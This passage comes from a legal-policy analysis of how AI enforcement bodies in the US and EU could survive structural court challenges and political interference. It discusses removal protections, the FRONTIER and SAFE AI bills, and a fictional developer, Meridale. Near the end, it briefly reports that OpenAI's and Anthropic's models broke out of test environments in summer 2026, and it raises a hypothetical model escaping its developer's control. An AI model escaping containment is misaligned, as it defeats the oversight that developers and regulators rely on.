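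The shareholders still did not get the agreement cancelled. The Supreme Court (2021) held that the directors' acts were not automatically void, because the directors had been properly appointed. The shareholders had to show that the directors' protection from dismissal had harmed them. The Court said there would be such harm if, for example, a court had blocked a President's attempt to dismiss the director, or a President had said publicly that he would dismiss the director if the statute allowed it. The case went back to the lower courts, and in 2023 the Fifth Circuit ruled against the shareholders again.

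Justice Thomas doubted that the agency had acted unlawfully. The Constitution overrides an invalid clause from the day Congress enacts it, so in his view the President had always been free to dismiss the director. Lucia, by contrast, did not have to show that a properly appointed judge would have decided his case differently.

Gamboa (2025) argues that some lower courts have read *Collins* too broadly and made the burden of proof almost insurmountable. The article would apply *Collins* only when a company wants to undo a past decision. That limit would help a company trying to stop a hearing, but not one that has already been fined.

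After *Slaughter*, companies have even less reason to raise removal claims against the FTC. The President can now dismiss its commissioners at will, so a company could hardly argue that their old protection affected a decision made after June 2026. A claim about one earlier period would fit *Collins* better, because in 2025 a district court ordered Rebecca Slaughter reinstated after the President had dismissed her, which resembles the Supreme Court's first example in that case. But a company would still have to show that her vote changed the result, and the Republican commissioners outnumbered her.

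Removal claims are still useful against some officials, because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, *Slaughter* left the protection of inferior officers and administrative law judges unsettled. The Fifth Circuit treats removal clauses as binding on the President until Congress repeals them or a court strikes them down. If a federal AI office used in-house judges who were protected from removal, a developer that could sue in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, might stop a hearing before it began. In most other places, the developer would do better to look for a faulty appointment or demand a jury.

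### Routes to court in the European Union

EU law has no close equivalent of *Axon*. A company can normally challenge only a measure that settles an institution's position, not the steps leading up to it. A developer therefore could not ask the General Court to stop an AI Act investigation on the ground that the Commission should not be both investigator and judge. It could challenge a binding order made during the investigation, such as an interim measure, but would otherwise have to wait for the final decision.

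To cancel an EU measure directly, a company must bring an action for annulment within two months of the measure's publication or notification. Court rules add ten days for distance. The Commission fined X's companies on 5 December 2025, and they sued on 16 February 2026.

A company that misses the deadline for challenging a general rule may get another chance when the Commission applies the rule to it. If the Commission fined a developer in 2028 under a 2026 regulation, the developer could challenge the fine and ask the court not to apply the regulation, which is called a plea of illegality. The Austrian bank Hypo Vorarlberg used one against the legislation under which it was charged a levy. If the plea succeeds, the court annuls the fine, but the regulation formally remains in force for everyone else.

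A company fined by a national authority challenges the fine in that country's courts. National judges can cancel the fine, but only the Court of Justice can declare an EU measure invalid, so they must refer that question to it. In *Petlichev*, decided on 12 February 2026, the Court held that national law may not force judges to go to their constitutional court before asking the Court of Justice about EU law. A company can therefore ask for a ruling on its EU objection without waiting for the constitutional court.

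These routes overlap when an EU body decides part of a case and a national authority decides the rest. Ireland's data protection authority proposed to fine WhatsApp for not telling people enough about how it used their data. Other countries' authorities objected, so in July 2021 the European Data Protection Board, the EU body in which they all sit, settled the dispute with a binding decision that, among other things, required a larger fine. The Irish authority then fined WhatsApp €225 million. WhatsApp challenged the fine in Ireland and the Board's decision in the General Court, which dismissed the case as inadmissible.

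On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) overturned that dismissal in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*. WhatsApp could sue because the Board's decision:

- was the Board's final position and bound the national authorities, even though the Irish decision came later;
- changed WhatsApp's own legal position;
- left the Irish authority no discretion on the points it covered.

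The Court sent the case back to the General Court without deciding whether the Board was right. It added that the Irish court should normally either wait for the outcome or itself refer the question of validity.

The AI Act has a comparable procedure. If one country restricts an AI system and another objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified. If the Commission approves it, the other countries must restrict the system too. The provider could cite *WhatsApp* to challenge the Commission's decision directly, but its case would be weaker if each country could choose what restriction to impose.

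The ruling also makes it riskier for companies to wait. In *TWD* (1994), the Court of Justice held that a company that clearly could have sued in the EU courts but missed the deadline cannot raise the same objection later in a national court. Now that companies can challenge the Board's binding decisions directly, they may lose their objections to those decisions if they challenge only the national fine. WhatsApp's two-month deadline for suing began when the Board published its decision online, although the Board never formally notified the company.

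When the court annuls a measure, it normally treats the measure as if it had never existed. But it can keep the measure's effects in place for a time, as it did with the platform fees, so that the institution can "fill any legal vacuum". The court would have less reason to preserve a fine, because no wider system depends on it. The Commission normally has to repay an annulled fine with interest.

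### What a successful objection would do for Meridale

Meridale, the fictional developer, took seven days to report a dangerous incident. Suppose a future federal AI office fined it $1 million after an in-house hearing, and the Commission fined it €10 million under the AI Act. The results in the table are inferences from the cases above and assume that each objection succeeds.

| Regulator | Successful objection | The fine | What the regulator can do next |
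|---|---|---|---|
| Federal office | Its director has invalid protection from dismissal | Probably stands | Continue as before, under a director the President can dismiss |
| Federal office | Its staff chose the hearing officer | Falls | Hold a new hearing before a properly appointed officer |
| Federal office | Meridale was entitled to a jury | Falls | Sue in court, in this and similar cases |
| Commission | Officials changed the decision after the commissioners voted | Falls | Adopt the decision again, correctly |
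| Commission | Its method for classifying the model belonged in a delegated act | Falls | Adopt the method properly and apply it to later incidents |
| Commission | The treaties do not allow the law that gives it this power | Falls | Stop, unless the legislature finds another legal basis |

The objection about the treaties would do the most damage but is the least likely to succeed. A ruling requiring a jury trial would affect many cases, but Meridale might not win one, because *Jarkesy* may not cover late reports. Only providers of the riskiest general-purpose models have to report serious incidents, so if the objection about the delegated act invalidated Meridale's classification, the Commission might be unable to show that Meridale had a duty to report at all.

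Most of the other objections, if successful, would only get Meridale a new proceeding. The report would still be late, and the regulator could prove that by comparing two dates. The regulator would have to act before any time limit on penalties ran out.

In New York, the attorney general would have to ask a court for the penalty, so none of the three American objections in the table would help Meridale. But if Congress had preempted the state's law, the attorney general could not win the case or bring it again while the preemption lasted.

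### Delay as a cost

Meridale may value the delay from a challenge more than the ruling. The FTC's case against Axon lasted from January 2020 to October 2023 without a final decision by the agency. A former SpaceX employee complained to the NLRB in December 2022, and the board still had not held a hearing when the Fifth Circuit ruled 32 months later.

European cases can take longer. WhatsApp spent more than four years establishing that it could sue over the Board's decision, before any EU court had considered whether the decision was lawful. Redoing a decision can take longer still. In 2010 the Commission fined 11 airlines about €800 million for fixing cargo charges. The General Court annulled the decision in 2015 because its reasoning contradicted its conclusions, and the Commission adopted a corrected version in 2017. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not rule on the airlines'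 appeals against that version until February 2026, more than 15 years after the original fines.

What a company must do while its challenge is pending depends on the jurisdiction. In the United States, a company that obtains an injunction pays nothing and does not have to attend the agency's hearing. A company fined by the European Commission normally has to pay the fine or provide a bank guarantee while it sues, but in Ireland the data protection authority cannot collect a contested fine until a court confirms it.

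The evidence gets older while the regulator waits. The engineers who handled an incident may leave, and the developer may withdraw the model involved. Other developers may also delay complying until they know whether the regulator can act against them.

Delaying a fine for a late report does little harm, but if a court halts a proceeding to correct a dangerous model, the model may stay in use with its fault. In *SpaceX*, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that neither the government nor the public suffers when a court stops an unlawful agency proceeding. That reasoning is easier to accept in a dispute over severance agreements than in one over a model that helps people make weapons, where a judge deciding whether to grant an injunction could reasonably give public safety more weight.

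## Design choices that make an enforcement body durable

Legislators can prevent much of this litigation when they write the law, but the design choices that protect a regulator from companies' lawsuits may expose it to political pressure. A body is legally durable if courts would uphold its decisions against a structural challenge. It is politically durable if it could keep enforcing the law under a government that wanted it to stop or to target only the government's opponents.

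The two kinds of durability conflict most directly over dismissal. Since *Slaughter*, a federal regulator is less vulnerable to a legal challenge to its structure if the President can dismiss its head at will, but the President can then dismiss that head for fining a company friendly to the President.

Companies have almost no reason to sue the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, because it cannot compel them to do anything. But no statute protects the centre, and it has had little defence against the administration. In about April 2026, according to a report relayed by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November the centre had no permanent leader, ABC News reported.

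Agencies with a statutory basis can also disappear. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 no longer existed, and that changes in political control were one of the main causes.

### What each choice protects and what it costs

A detailed statute makes an enforcement body more durable in two ways. It leaves fewer gaps for judges to fill now that they no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law, and a President cannot cancel it by memo. However, a detailed law about AI becomes outdated quickly. A reasonable compromise is to put the duties, deadlines and penalties in the statute and leave technical measurements to rules. The duties should also apply without further action by an official. If a duty to report incidents begins only when an official sets up a reporting system, that official can postpone it indefinitely.

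Putting the regulator inside an existing department makes appointments simpler, because a Senate-confirmed secretary can appoint the inferior officers and overrule them. The department also already has lawyers and a payroll. But the secretary has other priorities, such as promoting American industry at the Commerce Department, and can move staff away from enforcement. A new commission has a clearer identity, but it cannot start work until the Senate confirms enough members.

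Senate confirmation of a regulator's head answers most objections under the Appointments Clause and gives senators some influence over the choice. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also require confirmation for inferior officers. The drawback is that posts can stay vacant, because a President who dislikes the regulator can decline to nominate anyone.

Congress could also use procedure to limit a President's influence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, such as those on public notice and comment. A quorum rule lets the Senate keep a commission from acting by refusing to confirm members. On a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority rule means the President's appointees need the support of at least one member from the other side. Quorum and supermajority rules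 can both leave an agency slow or unable to act.

*Slaughter* makes that drawback worse, because a President can now cause the deadlock by dismissing members. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left it one member short of a quorum. A supermajority rule is just as easy to defeat. If a five-seat commission needs four votes to act, dismissing two members stops it. If it needs four-fifths of the members in office, a President can dismiss the members who are opposed, and the rest can then meet the threshold.

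Having courts impose penalties avoids most of the problem with the right to a jury trial, but the regulator then depends on the Justice Department to sue. Congress could instead give the regulator its own power to sue, an option the Congressional Research Service lists. Even then, the President could stop a case by dismissing the regulator's leaders.

Protected funding works best when a fixed sum is transferred automatically, without the director having to request it, as the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must. This type of funding weakens Congress's yearly control over the budget, though Congress can still cut the sum.

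A severability clause adds little, because courts that strike down part of a law already tend to keep the rest. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck an exception from a ban on automated calls and left the ban in force. Congress gets more from a fallback, a provision that sets out what happens if a court rejects the preferred design. The 1985 budget law at issue in *Bowsher v. Synar* gave a role in ordering spending cuts to an official whom only Congress could remove. Its drafters expected a challenge, so they added a fallback procedure in which Congress itself would vote on the cuts. That procedure took effect when the Supreme Court struck down the official's role.

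Sharing enforcement with states or private plaintiffs keeps a law enforceable if the federal regulator stops working. Federal laws such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act have long let state attorneys general sue. A developer could object that these officials enforce federal law outside the President's control, a concern the Supreme Court raised in *Printz v. United States* (1997) about local police running federal background checks on gun buyers. Private plaintiffs can sue in federal court only if the violation concretely harmed them, and a late incident report usually harms nobody in particular.

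| Choice | Main threat it meets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed statute | Claims that the regulator lacks power; a hostile President | Goes out of date |
| Office inside a department | Appointment and supervision challenges | The secretary can neglect it |
| New commission | Quiet neglect inside a department | Slow to start; several appointments to get right |
| Senate-confirmed head | Appointment challenges | Vacancies |
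| Quorum and supermajority rules | One-party decisions | Deadlock, which a President can cause |
| Penalties imposed by courts | Jury challenges | Slower, costlier cases |
| Its own power to sue | A Justice Department that will not act | More lawyers; the President still controls it |
| Protected funding | Budget starvation | Less control for Congress |
| Severability clause | Loss of the whole law over one defect | Adds little to what courts already do |
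| Fallback provisions | A gap after a court defeat | A more complicated law |
| Shared enforcement | A federal regulator that stops enforcing | Inconsistent cases; a possible Article II objection |

### The FRONTIER Act in court

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June and followed it with a narrower bill on frontier models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the narrower bill as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party, and shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July.

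The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and receive incident reports within 72 hours. Large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would have to publish risk frameworks, register and hire an auditor every year. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

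The legal basis is sound in substance. Congress would name the official, list the duties and define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of specified kinds. That is far more guidance than courts require. The drafting is careless, though. The bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter, so the definition of "frontier developer" depends on a "subsection (l)" that the definitions section does not contain. A judge would probably work out that this means the twelfth definition, "frontier model", because l is the twelfth letter. Still, the error affects who must obey the law, and Congress could easily fix it.

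The bill protects nobody from dismissal, so *Slaughter* does not threaten it. The method of appointment is easier to challenge. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which is lawful only for an inferior officer. Because the bill does not expressly let the Secretary overrule the Under Secretary's rules or licensing decisions, a developer could cite *Arthrex* to argue that the Under Secretary is not an inferior officer. The government would answer, with support from *Braidwood*, that the Secretary can dismiss the Under Secretary at will and supervises the whole department. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that allows the Secretary to review all of the Under Secretary's decisions.

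Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued, or $10,000 a day for failing to register. Only a court could impose them, in a suit brought by the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general. This largely avoids the problem in *Jarkesy*, because the Commerce Department could not impose penalties itself.

Emergency orders are harder to defend. Suppose the Secretary served Meridale, the fictional developer, with a provisional order on 1 March suspending one of its models. Meridale could ask for a hearing the next day. The Secretary would have until 1 April to decide, and until then no court could consider whether the model was dangerous. If the Secretary then issued a final order, Meridale could challenge it in the federal trial court in Washington. The order would lapse on 30 June unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings.

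Courts have upheld emergency orders issued before a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to stop dangerous mining immediately. But mine operators who asked for temporary relief were entitled to a response within five days, while Meridale could wait 30 days. A court might find that too long if the order stopped a company's main product. Congress could shorten the period or let judges grant temporary relief.

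If Meridale ignored a final order, it would risk a penalty of $10 million a day, and the court hearing the penalty case could not reconsider whether the order was valid. Meridale would probably lose if it objected that the Commerce Department had conclusively decided the central fact without a jury. An order to stop a dangerous activity resembles an injunction, which judges have always issued without juries, and a jury could still decide whether Meridale had disobeyed the order. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld a similar limit on reconsidering validity in prosecutions under wartime price controls because sellers had a separate way to challenge the prices.

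The bill makes an exception for constitutional claims about the Secretary's structure or authority, which a company could bring immediately. The exception preserves the jurisdiction of "a court of the United States", and a developer could argue that this includes courts in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit's *SpaceX* ruling would help it. A company that thought the Secretary had misjudged its model would therefore have a reason to reframe its complaint as a structural one. The Secretary is Senate-confirmed and removable at will, so the structural claim would have little merit, but it might still cause delay.

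The private verifiers' role would be legally secure because they would make no binding decisions. A verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections. The bill would penalise a developer for not responding, but it does not list failure to follow a recommendation as a violation. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary, who would decide what to do.

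### The FRONTIER Act under a hostile administration

The bill would fare worse against an administration that disliked it. Officials could disable much of it without asking Congress for anything:

- They could license no verifiers. Very large developers must retain one only after the Under Secretary has licensed a verifier with the capacity to take on work, and the bill sets no deadline for granting a licence. A court could order the department to issue overdue rules, but it would struggle to make it approve an applicant.
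- They could raise the thresholds. The Under Secretary may increase the computing, revenue and spending levels that bring a developer under the law, but may not lower them. The new levels must still cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but the developers released from the law would have no reason to sue.
- They could keep the states out. State attorneys general may opt in under federal regulations that the Under Secretary is allowed, but not clearly required, to write.
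- They could take over a state's case. A federal lawsuit would pause a state's lawsuit over the same violation, and a weak settlement might end it.
- They could request little money. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registration, so reviewing incidents and licensing verifiers would depend on ordinary appropriations.

The annual audit is sturdier. It becomes compulsory a year after enactment, and the auditor does not need a federal licence.

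The bill does more to restrain an administration that wants to misuse its powers. The Secretary would have to explain each final order in writing and publish it, and would have to send Congress every emergency order within three days. Other officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That might have forced the administration to justify more fully its 2026 action against two Anthropic models, although it could have avoided the procedure by giving a different reason. The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published relevant methods, so a Secretary could skip the assessment by publishing none.

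Preemption makes these weaknesses more serious. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets of the preemption clause. The clause has no starting date, so it would presumably apply immediately, while the federal duties to publish frameworks and hire auditors would begin a year later. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal version might not survive review. The commentary also criticises the bill for inviting the public to report incidents without protecting employees who do so from losing their jobs.

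Severability makes that bet look worse. The bill has no severability clause, but a court that struck down its enforcement provisions would probably leave the rest in force, including the preemption of state law. Developers would then face neither federal nor state enforcement. Congress could prevent this by providing that state laws revive if a court blocks the federal provisions or if the Commerce Department fails to set up the reporting system on time.

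The states would have one argument even under the July text of the bill, which bars them from enforcing "new substantive obligations" but does not define "new". New York could say that the obligations in its RAISE Act are not new because the act predates the federal law. The sponsors' summary contradicts that reading, but a judge would start with the words of the statute.

### Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI Act

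In November 2026 Trahan proposed revisions that address several of these problems. The revisions would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. They would also keep outside evaluators, add corrective orders and preserve stronger state laws.

Senate confirmation would remove most of the legal doubt about the appointment. It would not make the office independent, because the President could dismiss the assistant secretary at will and leave the post to a temporary official. Under the July text, it is unsettled whether the President could dismiss the Under Secretary directly or would have to act through the Commerce Secretary. The revisions would therefore make the office less vulnerable to legal challenge and give the Senate a say in who leads it, but they might also make it easier for the President to remove its head.

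Corrective orders would fill the gap between a recommendation that a developer can ignore and an emergency suspension. If a Senate-confirmed official issued them after considering an evaluator's findings, the evaluator would remain subordinate to government. Developers would probably challenge these orders more often than recommendations, because an order can cost them money. Penalties for disobeying an order should still go through a court.

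Preserving stronger state laws would do the most to make enforcement politically durable. If the federal office closed, stopped accepting reports or lost in court, New York's office could continue under state law. But developers might have to satisfy several regulators about the same model.

A different group of House members released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power over dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which makes it closer to Trahan's revisions than to the July bill. Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, was still seeking comments before writing the bill's text. Its legal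 durability will depend on that text, especially on who can order a penalty and how soon a developer can go to court.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups had asked for a similar arrangement in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026). They called for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Their argument was about safety and public trust, but a federal floor would also let state regulators keep enforcing their own rules if a court struck down the federal body.

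### A separate EU agency or the Commission

In the EU, enforcement by the Commission is less vulnerable to legal challenge than enforcement by a separate agency, because the Commission's powers raise no *Meroni* objection. Such an agency's first large fine would probably become a test case. Transferring enforcement to an agency would also create a period in which a developer could dispute which body should finish an investigation.

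An agency would have some political advantages. Closing it or reducing its tasks would require new EU legislation, whereas the Commission can reorganise its own departments. The AI Act entrusts supervision to the AI Office, but the Commission decides how many people work there and which cases reach the commissioners. An agency's director could also publish findings that a commissioner might prefer to delay during a trade negotiation. These advantages depend on the agency's budget and management board, and national governments influence both.

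The EU already uses a compromise for medicines. The European Medicines Agency evaluates many new drugs for the whole EU, but the Commission formally authorises their sale and must explain in detail if it intends to depart from the agency's opinion. An AI agency could similarly test models and draft decisions for the Commission to adopt. This would satisfy *Meroni* as long as the Commission really examined the drafts, and it would leave a public record when the Commission overrode a technical finding for political reasons. It would add a step in urgent cases, so the Commission would need to keep its own power to order interim measures.

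The EU legislature could improve political durability more easily by letting a national authority take over a case when the AI Office declines its request to act or misses the four-month deadline for answering. National authorities now have no such power over systems that the Office alone supervises. With this change, developers would lose some of the consistency that the Omnibus was meant to provide.

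### Commissions, executive offices and dispersed enforcement

Supporters of commissions can no longer promise that members will be safe from dismissal, but commissions have other advantages. Members vote publicly and can publish dissents, and a President who wants to change a commission's direction may have to dismiss several people. A President may still dismiss the dissenters, as happened at the FTC. Rachel Barkow, a law professor, argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawmakers relied too much on removal protection. She pointed to other safeguards, such as secure funding, limits on officials' moves to and from industry, and the power to publish information. *Slaughter* does not forbid any of these.

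Supporters of an executive office argue that it can act faster than a commission and that voters would know whom to blame for a bad decision. If a model escaped its developer's control on a Saturday, a secretary could sign an order that night, while a commission might still be assembling a quorum. An office inside a department can also draw on the government's intelligence and cybersecurity staff, which matters when some of the evidence is classified. Critics reply that a secretary could use the same power just as quickly against a company that has displeased the President.

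Dividing enforcement among several bodies avoids relying on one trustworthy regulator. The Congressional Research Service lists breaking up agencies and distributing their powers as an option for Congress after *Slaughter*. Enforcement by states and private plaintiffs would disperse power further, since the President cannot dismiss either. A developer would have to persuade several enforcers, in different places and of different parties, to leave it alone. But small offices may lack the skill to examine a frontier model. As of September 2026, New York's office had only just hired its first full-time employee. Several weak regulators might also request the same documents while each assumed that another was checking the model.

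These positions differ on values and on facts, including whether dismissing several commissioners is harder for a President than dismissing one official. Recent experience suggests that it is only slightly harder. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump has removed dozens of officials from independent commissions in his second term, and members of at least eight agencies sued.

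How fast an AI regulator needs to act also matters. A commission's delays are tolerable if most violations are late reports and weak safety plans. But if models regularly break out of test environments, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in the summer of 2026, a regulator that needs weeks to vote will mostly act after the fact. A law could give emergency powers to a secretary and ordinary rules to a commission, though developers would then argue about which one had authority.

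It is also unclear whether state offices can do the technical work. The first real evidence will come in 2027, when New York and Illinois start receiving incident reports. How often an office finds something the developer missed or played down will be better evidence of its ability than the number of reports, which will show little.

A hostile government's actions are the hardest thing to predict. Quorums, hearings and published reasons protect well against a government that wants to punish a particular developer, because they slow it down. But they don't stop a government from leaving posts empty and reports unread, and may even help it do so. The American administration has given examples of both problems. In 2026 it blocked two of Anthropic's models and stopped its own testing centre from publishing assessments. If the President can dismiss the head of a federal office, state enforcement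 is the best available protection against neglect. A law that displaces the states should at least restore their powers when the federal office stops working.
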